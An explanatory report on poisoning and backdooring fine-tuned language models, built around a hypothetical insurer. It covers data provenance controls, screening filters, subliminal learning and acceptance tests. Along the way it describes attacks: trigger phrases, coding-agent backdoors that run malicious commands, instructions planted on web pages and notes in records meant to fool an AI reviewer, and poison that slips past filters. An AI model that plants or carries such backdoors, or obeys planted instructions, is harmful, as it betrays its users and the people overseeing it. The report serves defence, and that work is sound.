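Some assistants train continually on users' ratings and corrections. Banerjee and Aarne call this data "semi-public", because anyone who can use the product can contribute to it, and they warn that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour without breaking into any system. The first step for such a model is to stop the updates, because otherwise a clean replacement may learn the same behaviour again.

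Undoing poisoned updates is harder if each update builds on the last. Suppose the insurer updates its assistant every week and discovers after week 30 that poisoned feedback began in week 12. Every version since then is suspect, so it has to return to week 11 and repeat 19 updates with checked feedback. If it instead trains a new adapter from the base model each week, on all the feedback it has approved so far, it can remove the bad records and run one job. At 15 chip-hours a week, training this way costs about $2,100 a year, which is a small price to avoid repeating a series of updates. A service that updates a much larger model every hour may not be able to afford it.

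Testers can easily miss slow changes if they compare each version only with the previous one. If an attacker shifts some answers by half a percentage point a week, an alert set at two points never triggers, yet after a year the shift is 26 points. The insurer should compare each version with the first approved release, using a fixed set of test messages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that this comparison is worthless if someone has poisoned the reference data, so users' feedback should never enter the test set.

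The US National Security Agency recommends digitally signing trusted revisions to training data, including those from real-world feedback, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). A signature would show who approved each week's batch and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but not whether the customers' ratings were honest.

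## Checking where fine-tuning data comes from

The insurer's new fine-tuning dataset starts empty, so before anyone reads its records, the insurer can control who supplies them and what happens to them between arrival and training. These controls take little time compared with 833 hours of reading. They reduce the number of people who could plant a poisoned record, and when one is found, they let the insurer find everything else from the same person. They can't detect a poisoned record that is well disguised.

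### How records reach a fine-tuning dataset

Few companies write all their own training examples. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a guide from the British law firm Penningtons, lists other places training data can come from: datasets bought from vendors, web pages, internal company files, employee feedback, and model updates that bring in new sources.

Public datasets are the easiest for an outsider to tamper with, because many accept contributions. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust.

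Contractors can also poison fine-tuning data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that supervised fine-tuning and preference training may deliberately draw on large numbers of people. In preference training, a contractor can poison the data even if the text itself is harmless, for example by marking a German answer as better than an English one when the message contains "silver teapot". Users can do the same through their ratings, and a company usually knows much less about its users than about its contractors.

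Companies also use other models to write training examples, and those models may have backdoors. If the model is an agent that browses the web, an attacker can put instructions on a page it visits. When the agent follows them, the record of its session goes into the dataset, even though the attacker never had access to the company's systems. For each synthetic example, the company should therefore log the exact version of the model that wrote it and the pages that model read.

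Harmful data doesn't always come from an attacker. Penningtons cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with no indication that the code was insecure. The model then gave unsafe answers to questions unrelated to programming. An honest engineer who fine-tuned a model on a company's old software could conceivably cause the same problem, and checking the engineer's identity would not prevent it.

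### The controls in order

This table follows a record from its source to the training run.

| Control | Attack it stops | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved sources | An engineer downloads a stranger's poisoned dataset | Delay while someone assesses each new source | Records from a source that isn't on the list |
| Personal login for each contributor | A stranger submits records or poses as staff | Fewer contributions, especially anonymous ratings | Stored records with no matching login |
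| Limit on records per contributor | One person supplies enough poison for a backdoor | More contributors, or more reading | Several new accounts, each just under the limit |
| Hash and signature on arrival | Someone alters stored records | Looking after the signing keys | A mismatch, or no alarm when someone tests the check |
| Quarantine | New poison goes straight into training | Less recent data | Training records with no release date |
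| Different people to approve data and launch training | One dishonest employee or stolen account gets poison into a model | A second person's time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the records |
| Dataset versions that nobody can edit | Someone swaps records after approval | Awkward deletions | Two different hashes for one version |
| Log linking each training run to its records | None, but it shortens the clean-up | A little storage | Nobody can list the records behind an old adapter |

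### Choosing who can supply records

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using only authoritative sources where possible. But even an authoritative source can suddenly become unsafe. On 18 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained code that stole login credentials as soon as Python started. They were on PyPI, the main public site for Python software, under the package's real name. Almost any company would have approved Microsoft as a source. The insurer should therefore approve a specific version of a dataset, and assess the next version as if it came from a new source.

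Logins don't protect the data if someone steals them. The security firm StepSecurity describes an attacker who used a stolen publishing token to upload a malicious package directly to PyPI, skipping the project's normal release process. This left a file on the public site that the release process never produced. The insurer can similarly compare its stored records with its submission log every day to look for records that are missing from the log.

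On 5 June 2026, the attacker used the same contributor's account to put malicious files in one of Microsoft's code repositories. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in under two minutes. After someone misuses an account even once, its owner needs to replace every password, token and key attached to it.

The limit per contributor has to be a fixed number of records, because a backdoor depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. AISLE cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a code model. A limit of 1% would have let one person supply 4,500 examples, about 225 times as many as the attack needed.

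A fixed limit of ten conversations per handler would leave the insurer short of data, though. If it has 40 claims handlers, the limit would yield only 400 conversations, but a dataset of 20,000 needs an average of 500 from each handler. The insurer could instead require a colleague to read any records a handler supplies after the first ten, or start with a dataset of 2,000, which needs an average of only 50 from each handler.

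Limits work much better for ratings from the public. If each user can supply only two ratings, an attacker needs ten accounts to supply 20. But an attacker can easily open ten accounts if each one requires only a made-up email address.

The insurer should also record who wrote each half of a conversation. Customers can put any phrase in a message, but the handler writes the reply. If the poison consists of German replies to English messages, the insurer should start by investigating the handlers, or anyone who could edit the conversations afterwards.

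### Protecting records before training

An ordinary laptop can hash the insurer's 20,000 conversations, about 66 megabytes of text, in under a second. The insurer can then sign a single list of all the hashes. The NSA recommends signing a dataset when it arrives and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. It advises using quantum-resistant signatures for fine-tuning and preference data as well as pretraining data.

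A hash only helps if the software checks it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026 in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents used a hash to specify the reviewed version of a plugin, but never checked that the code they received matched it. The insurer can test for this fault by changing one character in a copy of a signed dataset and trying to train on the altered copy; if training starts, the check isn't working.

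After hashing, new records should wait in quarantine. In *Development-time threats*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends keeping externally obtained data, data preparation and training in separate areas, each with its own access rules. A week in quarantine gives a supplier time to discover a problem and warn its customers. An assistant that learns from users every day would always be a week behind, but that delay is probably acceptable when anyone can submit feedback.

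OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and deploy the data used in post-training. At the insurer, a claims manager might approve the records and an engineer launch the run, with neither able to do the other's job. This control is likely to fail when the manager gets busy and approves everything without reading it. That is easy to spot in the log, because a team of five needs more than five weeks to read 20,000 conversations. If the conversations were approved the afternoon they arrived, nobody read most of them.

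Once the manager has approved a dataset, nobody should be able to edit it. Corrections should go into a new version. The NSA recommends using a signed database that people can add to but not alter, and checking its certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

Deletion is harder to handle because customers may have a legal right to make the insurer erase their conversations. The NSA accepts that some old material will have to be deleted. The insurer can delete the text, record who deleted it and why, and approve a new version without it.

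For each training run, the log should record the dataset version, the base model, the settings, the person who started the run and the hash of the finished adapter. OWASP advises checking the model's files against that hash before every release, which would reveal edited weights. To test the log, the insurer can pick an adapter from last year and ask someone to list the records used to train it.

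### Microsoft's poisoned coding models

All these controls apply to the insurer's own data, so attackers can avoid them by fine-tuning a model themselves and publishing it. Minnich and colleagues warned about such models in November 2026. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that warning, shows how one would work.

The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models on records of coding sessions, some of them poisoned. If the agent read a trigger while working, which could be in a file or anything else it read, the model issued a malicious command in the standard format that agent software runs automatically. The model could also carry on with the user's task. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to find leftover notes in some code and gets the right answer, while the malicious command runs alongside the search. In the most successful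 set-up, the probability that a triggered input produced the command was 96.2%.

Fine-tuning on the poisoned sessions made the models worse at programming. A little reinforcement learning reversed most or all of that decline but left the backdoor in place. Some of the resulting poisoned models beat the clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a company choosing by test scores might well have picked a poisoned model. An attacker could also make the backdoor work only in one company's agent software, so a customer who tested the model in a different program would see nothing wrong.

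Syros and colleagues gave their attacker control of the entire training process. The attack's success rates therefore don't show what would happen if someone slipped the same records into another company's dataset. The researchers also found coding agents harder to backdoor than ordinary chat models.

If the poison did arrive as a dataset, the insurer's controls would have a reasonable chance of stopping it. A dataset from an unknown publisher would not be on the approved list. A human reader might also notice the poisoned sessions, because they included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger, and the attack almost never worked without that reasoning.

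If the poison arrived in a downloaded checkpoint, the insurer would never see the poisoned records. The file's hash would match the published one, since the attacker published both. Syros and colleagues say no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoors. The approved list therefore has to cover models as well as datasets, and the insurer should be wary of an unknown publisher's fine-tune even if it tops a benchmark.

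The NSA suggests asking model developers to certify that they used no data known to be compromised, but an honest developer could certify this without knowing that the data was poisoned. NIST recommends treating a model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the rest so that hostile output does limited harm, which is probably more useful advice for coding agents.

### When an honest supplier signs poisoned data

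Suppose the insurer buys 5,000 sample conversations from a reputable supplier. The supplier paid contractors to write them, and one contractor put "silver teapot" and a German reply into 60 of them. The supplier doesn't know this when it hashes and signs the files. The insurer finds that the signature is valid, the hashes match and the supplier is on its approved list. It quarantines the dataset for a week, during which nobody reports a problem, and then trains on it.

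Every check gave the correct answer, but none could show what a contractor had done a month earlier. The limit per contributor didn't help either, because the insurer saw the supplier as one contributor when there had been dozens.

Once the German replies appear, the insurer can at least trace the phrase to that purchase and set aside all 5,000 conversations. If the supplier recorded who wrote each one, the supplier can find the contractor's other work and warn everyone who bought it. The insurer should therefore ask for a contributor number with every record it buys, so that it can apply its own limits. The number needn't reveal the person's name.

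Something similar has already happened with software. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that on 1 June 2026, attackers hijacked the credentials an automated system used to publish packages under Red Hat's name. They released malicious code in more than 90 versions of 32 packages. These versions carried signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, so checking the signatures would have falsely reassured users.

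Standards for signing AI models are newer than those for software. A model is harder to sign than an ordinary program file because it comes as several files, including its weights, its settings and sometimes the code that runs it. OWASP notes that a change to any of them could be malicious, so the signature has to cover them all. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, although OWASP's page still describes an OpenSSF standard as in preparation. The software hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the resulting list.

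The same approach would work for a folder of training records, although no standard specifically for signing datasets seems to be in general use. Content credentials attach a signed history to an individual photo or document. The NSA recommends them but warns that they don't show whether the content is true.

### Official advice and legal duties

Most of the official documents are advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the NSA guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which only encourages organisations to review the guidance. NIST calls its taxonomy "voluntary guidance".

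Some of the NSA's advice is poorly suited to backdoors in language models. It recommends outnumbering the poisoned examples with clean data if there are few of them, but extra clean data made hardly any difference in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. The NSA also advises that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to reflect a change in the world than an attack, but an attacker could cause the same slow change by gradually shifting answers through user feedback. The agencies are more cautious about filtering, which they call "a best-effort endeavor" because nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for web-sized datasets.

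ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a newer standard from a European standards body. It sets minimum security measures for the whole life of an AI system and covers data poisoning among other threats, according to wired-gov, which republishes British government notices. It builds partly on Britain's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security, which the government said it would update to match. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that ETSI announced the standard on 15 January 2026, after national standards organisations formally approved it. Companies are obliged to follow a standard like this only if a law or contract requires it.

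The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data. The requirement also covers tampering with "pre-trained components", so it extends to poisoned base models. It doesn't specify which controls to use or how much poison they must catch.

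This duty doesn't apply yet. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The listed uses include pricing life and health insurance, but probably not using an assistant to draft replies about claims.

The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for its security. A company that only uses the system has lighter duties, but it may become the provider if it substantially modifies it, and fine-tuning could count as such a modification. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft law, explains that the security requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. Limits on what a model can do might therefore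 count towards compliance, alongside checks on its training data.

Article 55, which already applies, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, but doesn't mention poisoned data. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems with both articles.

Britain has no single equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Penningtons explains that existing regulators apply broad principles such as security and accountability, and that the Act can still cover a British company if clients in the EU use its system's output.

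A contract can create duties where the law doesn't. Penningtons recommends warranties about the integrity of the data, a right to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a clear statement of who pays if the system causes harm. These terms give an honest supplier a reason to check its contractors and give the insurer someone to recover its costs from. Penningtons also suggests setting a maximum age for training documents, to keep a model current. The insurer should make an exception for conversations it stored before the attack began, because they are among the safest data it has.

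## Screening fine-tuning records for poison

The dishonest contractor's 60 "silver teapot" records passed every check on their origin, so only a check on their content could have stopped them. Software can screen 20,000 conversations in minutes and give people a short list to read, but existing filters catch nearly all of some kinds of poison and almost none of others.

### Rules, word counts and duplicates

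Rule-based filters need the fewest resources. The insurer can search for things that don't belong in claims conversations, such as links to unknown sites, computer commands and replies in a different language from the message. The language rule would have caught all 60 of the contractor's records before anyone knew about the trigger.

A duplicate search finds records that share long runs of text. An attacker who needs dozens of poisoned records may well write them from one template. Honest claims handlers also paste in standard paragraphs, so the insurer should exclude its standard wording before searching.

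Word counts can expose a trigger that no rule anticipated. The filter compares new data with a trusted set of about the same size, such as last year's conversations:

ratio = count in the new data / count in the trusted data (or 1, if the count is zero)

If "teapot" appears 60 times in the new data and never in the old, its ratio is 60. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind on records containing the made-up trigger "BadMagick". It caught all of them and flagged no clean ones.

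An attacker can avoid this by choosing ordinary words. If "policy number" appears 12,000 times in last year's data and the attacker adds 60 more, the ratio is 1.005. The insurer can make evasion harder by checking whether any phrase turns up unusually often with a particular kind of reply, such as one that is very short, hostile or in another language. But it has to think of the right kind of reply to check.

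### Language models as reviewers

A company with examples of earlier poison can train a classifier to recognise more of it. Without examples, it can ask a general language model to review the records. Draganov and colleagues tested such a reviewer, which read 1,000 records, listed suspicious themes, and then checked every record against the list. It caught all the "BadMagick" records but also flagged 6% of the clean ones. On a dataset with no poison it flagged 7.8%, which would mean 3,900 false alarms in 50,000 records.

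Reviewers do much better with a description of the attack. In one set of training records, facts about Hitler made a model take on his persona. A reviewer given this description caught every record and flagged only 0.07% of the clean ones. It also caught every record in a set about Israeli dishes, where the word-count filter found none. Defenders rarely have such a description before an attack, but after an incident they may have part of one, as the insurer does: it can at least include German replies and silver teapots in its reviewer's instructions.

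The reviewer reads text that an attacker may have written, and a record could include a note claiming that a supervisor has already approved it. The insurer should therefore test its reviewer on records with such notes and allow it only to flag records.

### Outliers in a model's internal representations

Two records that look equally innocent can look quite different inside a model that has learned a backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, based a filter for image classifiers on this. A trigger is such a strong clue to the label the attacker wants that the model learns to amplify it, which pushes the poisoned images away from the clean ones in a shared direction. The filter works as follows:

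1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label, and record the model's internal representation of each, a list of numbers *R*(*x*), from one of its later layers.
3. Subtract the average representation, *R̄*, from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most. (This is the top singular vector.)
5. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
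6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Repeat for the other labels, then train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

This example represents each record with two numbers, although real representations contain hundreds or thousands. The eight records below have an average of (2, 4).

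| Record | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | (3, 2) | (1, −2) | 4 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| 6 | (2, 3) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 7 and 8, poisoned | (2, 10) | (0, 6) | 36 |

The second number varies far more than the first, so *v* is (0, 1) and each record's score is the square of the second number in the third column. A defender who expects at most two poisoned records removes three, which here are the two poisoned records and record 5, which is clean.

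Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a label with 5,000 clean ones. One screening pass usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In one of the harder cases it missed 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate after retraining fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

Rare poison is harder to separate. The researchers proved that the method works if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

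where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.5%, they must be about 35σ apart. The filter can still work below these distances, but without a guarantee.

Correctly labelled poison can defeat the filter. *Spectral Signatures* assumed that the attacker mislabels the poisoned images, which makes them stand out from the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter with 100 correctly labelled poisoned images among 800 images. The filter flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of them was poisoned. The same thing happens in the example if records 7 and 8 move to (2, 2). They are then exactly at the average and score zero, so the filter deletes three clean records instead.

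*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of code, where attacks that poisoned only 1% of the data succeeded every time. The insurer's conversations have no labels, so the insurer would have to group them another way, perhaps by type of claim.

### Newer filters for language models

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, do without labels by scoring each record separately. Their filter calculates how training on the record would change the model's last layer, then splits that change into simple patterns, each with a strength. If *p*ⱼ is pattern *j*'s share of the total strength of the top 16, the score is

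*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log 16

The score is close to 0 when one pattern dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The researchers expected poisoned records to score higher because each has to teach the model both its normal task and the trigger. The software sets the threshold at the dip between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups.

The filter was tested on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of the records poisoned. It caught every poisoned record in all 16 combinations and cut the attacks' success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. One attack used a biblical writing style as its trigger. A rival defence that deletes improbable words barely affected that attack, which still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

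GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record, so it could screen the insurer's 20,000 conversations in 7 to 17 minutes. It flagged few clean records on three of the datasets, but its published scores imply that it flagged about 9% of the clean records on the fourth. Every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link, which a simple duplicate search would probably have found, so GradSentry's perfect recall in these tests is weak evidence that it would catch subtler replies.

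A filter can also check messages when they reach the finished assistant. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, combines two measures: how far a message's internal representation lies from those of clean messages, and how strongly its changes from layer to layer follow a single direction. On average, the detector missed 6.3% of messages containing a trigger and rejected 5.9% of clean ones, but in one model it missed 44% of those whose trigger was a sentence structure. The researchers did not test it on training records, so for the insurer it would be a backup to screening those records.

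### Tracing a bad answer to its records

When an assistant has already given a bad answer, the insurer can work backwards. An influence function estimates how much one training record affected one answer:

influence = −*g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(record)

Each *g* is a gradient, which describes how small changes in the weights would affect the model's error on that text. *H* (unrelated to GradSentry's score) describes how those gradients change as the weights move. A large positive or negative result means that the record mattered. Li and colleagues start from this formula in *Δ-Influence*, their study of poisoned images. For a language model, *H* would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it or leave it out.

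These shortcuts can fail badly. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,000 records, 250 of them poisoned. The prefix "TY" triggered negative replies. For each bad reply, the researchers used several methods to pick the 250 records most responsible. Between 4% and 8% of the records picked by the older methods were poisoned, compared with the 5% expected from picking at random.

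The team's own method, RepT, got more than 99% right. It uses the model's internal state just before the reply begins, and how that state would have to change to produce the reply's first word. It then ranks the training records by how closely they match the bad answer on both. In a similar test, it took 22 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights and about five hours on one with 70 billion. It can also highlight the words within a record that mattered most.

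All the poisoned records in the test began with the same prefix, which must have made them easier to match. Anyone who knew the prefix could have searched for it. The method would be more useful to an insurer that had a strange answer and didn't know what had caused it. It can't screen records in advance because it needs a bad answer to start from.

### A trial fine-tune

A trial fine-tune may supply one. The insurer trains a throwaway adapter on the new records and tests it before training the one it will release. Running the trial on a small random sample would save little money and could miss the poison. A 10% sample of a dataset with 250 poisoned records would contain only about 25 of them, perhaps too few to plant the backdoor. Training on all 20,000 conversations takes about 10 chip-hours, or roughly $30, so the trial might as well use everything.

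Running a separate trial for each supplier is better still. The contractor's 60 records are 0.3% of the full dataset but 1.2% of the 5,000 from that supplier. If only that supplier's adapter misbehaves, the insurer also knows whose records to inspect.

The main weakness is that nobody can test a trigger they haven't thought of. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan simple questions, such as what they like best. A second model flagged something as off in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. This method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A standard automated auditing tool hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

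A trial can also help rank the records. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports that after two passes through poisoned data, a model predicted the poisoned answers much more easily than clean ones. On two of three tasks, essentially every poisoned answer was easier to predict than every clean one. A filter that removed the easiest records would therefore have worked very well. But many honest records are also easy to predict, including any that use the insurer's standard paragraphs.

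### Rewriting every record

A company can have a language model rewrite all its training data instead of searching it for poison. A backdoor forms because the same trigger keeps appearing with the same kind of reply. If the rewriting removes the trigger from some records, rewords it in others and makes harmful text harmless, the model being trained no longer has a consistent pair to learn.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (May 2026) tested rewriting records before fine-tuning. For each record, their software finds the three most similar examples in a trusted collection of harmless prompts. It then gives a rewriting model the record, those examples, and an instruction to remove any malicious intent. Fine-tuning uses only the rewritten version.

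They tried five attacks on four models. One trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", and two were the ordinary phrases "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". The other two attacks used several triggers, one at a time or all together. Each dataset had 800 records, half of them poisoned to make the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that a model answered instead of refusing, averaged over the five attacks.

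| Model | No defence | Simple paraphrase | Rewriting with harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5% | 50.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1% | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| Average | 74.6% | 41.0% | 30.7% |

Rewriting cut the attacks' success by more than half, but much of it remained. For the largest model, using the harmless examples worked hardly any better than a simple paraphrase. Half the data was poisoned, and results might be better with a more realistic proportion.

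The method also helped against poison with no trigger. The researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into 5,000 records, then collected one answer from each model to each of 323 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 69% of the requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 31% after fine-tuning on rewritten records.

When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean dataset and trained the same four models on it, average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability were between 0% and 2.4% higher than after training on the original. In one of the backdoor tests, rewriting raised the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes.

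Those benchmarks don't measure whether rewriting preserves a claim's dates and amounts, which is what the insurer would worry about. The insurer could at least compare the numbers in each record before and after rewriting. The rewriter also produced at most 256 tokens per record, less than a third the length of the insurer's average conversation. It was a community-made model with its refusals removed, so the insurer's list of approved sources might well exclude it.

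### Records that each look harmless

A model used to rewrite or generate training data can also pass on traits that reviewers could not detect by reading the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model began naming cats as its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

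In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest in adapters of moderate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. In one test of 50 questions, each answered 100 times, the original model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers. After fine-tuning, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same instructions as in training, but only 12.9% with no instructions. The researchers call the effect fragile, but the insurer uses a LoRA adapter and would probably keep the same instructions in training and in service, so it would meet both conditions.

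The original effect also largely failed to pass between unrelated models, but Draganov and colleagues overcame that limit. Their poison was a set of short, ordinary answers to everyday questions, written by a model with a hidden preference that none of the answers visibly expressed. The preference passed from Google's Gemma 3 to models including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Screening did almost nothing. Word counts and language-model reviewers caught at most 5.8% of these records, about the rate at which such filters flag clean ones. Even a reviewer with a full description of the attack was mostly guessing. Looking for hidden enthusiasm for the United Kingdom, it removed a record that correctly named Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre*. Against the pro-Reagan poison, the team compared three treatments by asking GPT-4.1, in 50 different ways, to name a favourite:

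| Treatment of the records | Share of answers naming Reagan |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 80% |
| Removal by the informed reviewer | 64% |
| Paraphrase of every answer by another model | 60% |

Spectral signatures also failed, probably because the signal is a slight shift in wording across thousands of answers, and no single answer contains enough of it to detect. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) likewise found that harmless-looking records can carry harmful behaviour past checks on individual records.

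Defenders have a partial answer to both findings. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of the institute's attacks with harmless questions. A reviewer told how the attacks worked caught all 1,035 poisoned records and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. Their main datasets for hidden preferences were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share. Mixing 2,000 poisoned records with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, since both mixes were 40% poisoned. A contractor who supplied 60 records out of 20,000 probably couldn't plant a preference this way. A supplier that generated the whole dataset with one model could, so the choice of supplier matters more than any filter for this kind of poison.

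### A review budget for 50,000 records

Suppose the insurer expands its dataset to 50,000 records, of which 250 are poisoned. Its filter has 95% recall and wrongly flags 2% of clean records:

- Poisoned records flagged: 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238
- Clean records flagged: 0.02 × 49,750 = 995
- Total flagged: about 1,230
- Poisoned records missed: about 12

Reading the flagged records takes 51 hours at two and a half minutes each, compared with 2,083 hours for the whole dataset. Five reviewers could finish the flagged records in two days. Nearly one flagged record in five is poisoned, so the reviewers would soon learn what to look for.

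The next table compares this with two sets of published results. The second row uses GradSentry's results on the dataset where it performed worst, and the third uses the word-count filter's results against hidden preferences.

| Recall | Clean records flagged | Total flagged | Hours of reading | Poisoned records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 1,230 | 51 | 12 |
| 100% | 9% | 4,730 | 197 | 0 |
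| 5% | 3.6% | 1,800 | 75 | 237 |

The third case is dangerous because the work looks much the same, so reviewers who spend 75 hours reading and find almost nothing wrong may conclude that the data is clean.

The insurer can estimate its filter's recall by planting 100 harmless imitations of poison and counting how many the filter flags. It must remove all 100 before training. If the filter flags 95, its true recall could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, so it might miss between 5 and 28 of the 250 poisoned records. The estimate applies only to poison that resembles the imitations.

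The risk from the 12 missed records depends on the type of attack and the harm it could do. They are far too small a share of the data to plant a hidden preference. For an ordinary backdoor, the number of records matters more than their share, and 12 is well below the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor but uncomfortably close to the 20 or so that were enough in one code model. An occasional reply in German would be a nuisance, but the insurer could not accept an agent that occasionally sends out passwords.

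The 12 missed records are not a random sample either, because a filter misses the records it scores as most normal. They could be the best-made examples of the attack or the whole of a second one. Before training, the insurer should delete the 238 it found, look up who supplied them, and set aside everything else from the same people. If one contractor wrote all 250, this removes the last 12 without anyone needing to recognise them.

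## Testing whether the remedy worked

The insurer has deleted its poisoned adapter and trained a new one on records that passed screening, and must now decide whether to release it. A developer that has retrained a base model or edited its weights faces the same decision. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020, concludes that repairs can reduce the threat but that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". A good test can still show how often a known trigger works and how likely the testers would have been to notice an unknown one.

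### An acceptance test for the insurer

The insurer should write down its checks and pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away an awkward failure. It might use these:

| Check | What the insurer runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Known trigger | 300 varied claims messages containing "silver teapot", one answer each | No German replies |
| Near variants | 20 variants of the phrase, in 300 messages each | No German replies |
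| Behaviour of concern | 3,000 messages without the phrase, covering every type of claim and some long conversations | No more German than from a clean reference model |
| Usefulness | The first 300 messages again, without the phrase | Reviewers find both sets of answers equally good |
| Refusals | 300 harmful requests | At most five points below the reference |
| Ordinary work | 500 past claims with known correct answers | At most five points below the reference |

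The developer should test the exact files it plans to release, with the chat template, instructions and settings it will use in service. Some testers turn off the randomness in a model's choice of words to make their results repeatable. The model then always gives its most likely answer, so the tests could easily miss a backdoor that fires in 7% of answers when the randomness is on.

The variants matter because backdoors often respond to more than the exact phrase used to plant them. The backdoor in *MirageBackdoor* (2026) kept working when the researchers reworded the trigger or moved it to another part of the prompt. Hughes and colleagues built a backdoor around Joe Biden's name that also responded to Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's, up to 97% of the time. The insurer still has its old assistant offline as evidence, so it can test a few hundred candidate phrases on that assistant and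 pick the 20 that most often produce German.

The clean reference model shows which odd results occur even without poisoning. It could be last year's assistant, if its base and data were sound, or the same base with an adapter trained on records the insurer's own staff wrote. Reese and colleagues found that models also learn misleading shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much like planted triggers. For example, the new assistant might answer in German because a customer mentions a shop in Dresden, and the reference model would probably do the same.

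Small differences from the reference mean little. Suppose the new assistant gives three German replies in 300 answers and the reference gives none in 300. If both were equally likely to reply in German, all three replies would come from the new assistant about one time in eight. With five replies, it would be about one time in 32. But for a behaviour that a clean model would never show, such as sending out passwords, a single occurrence is enough to fail the test.

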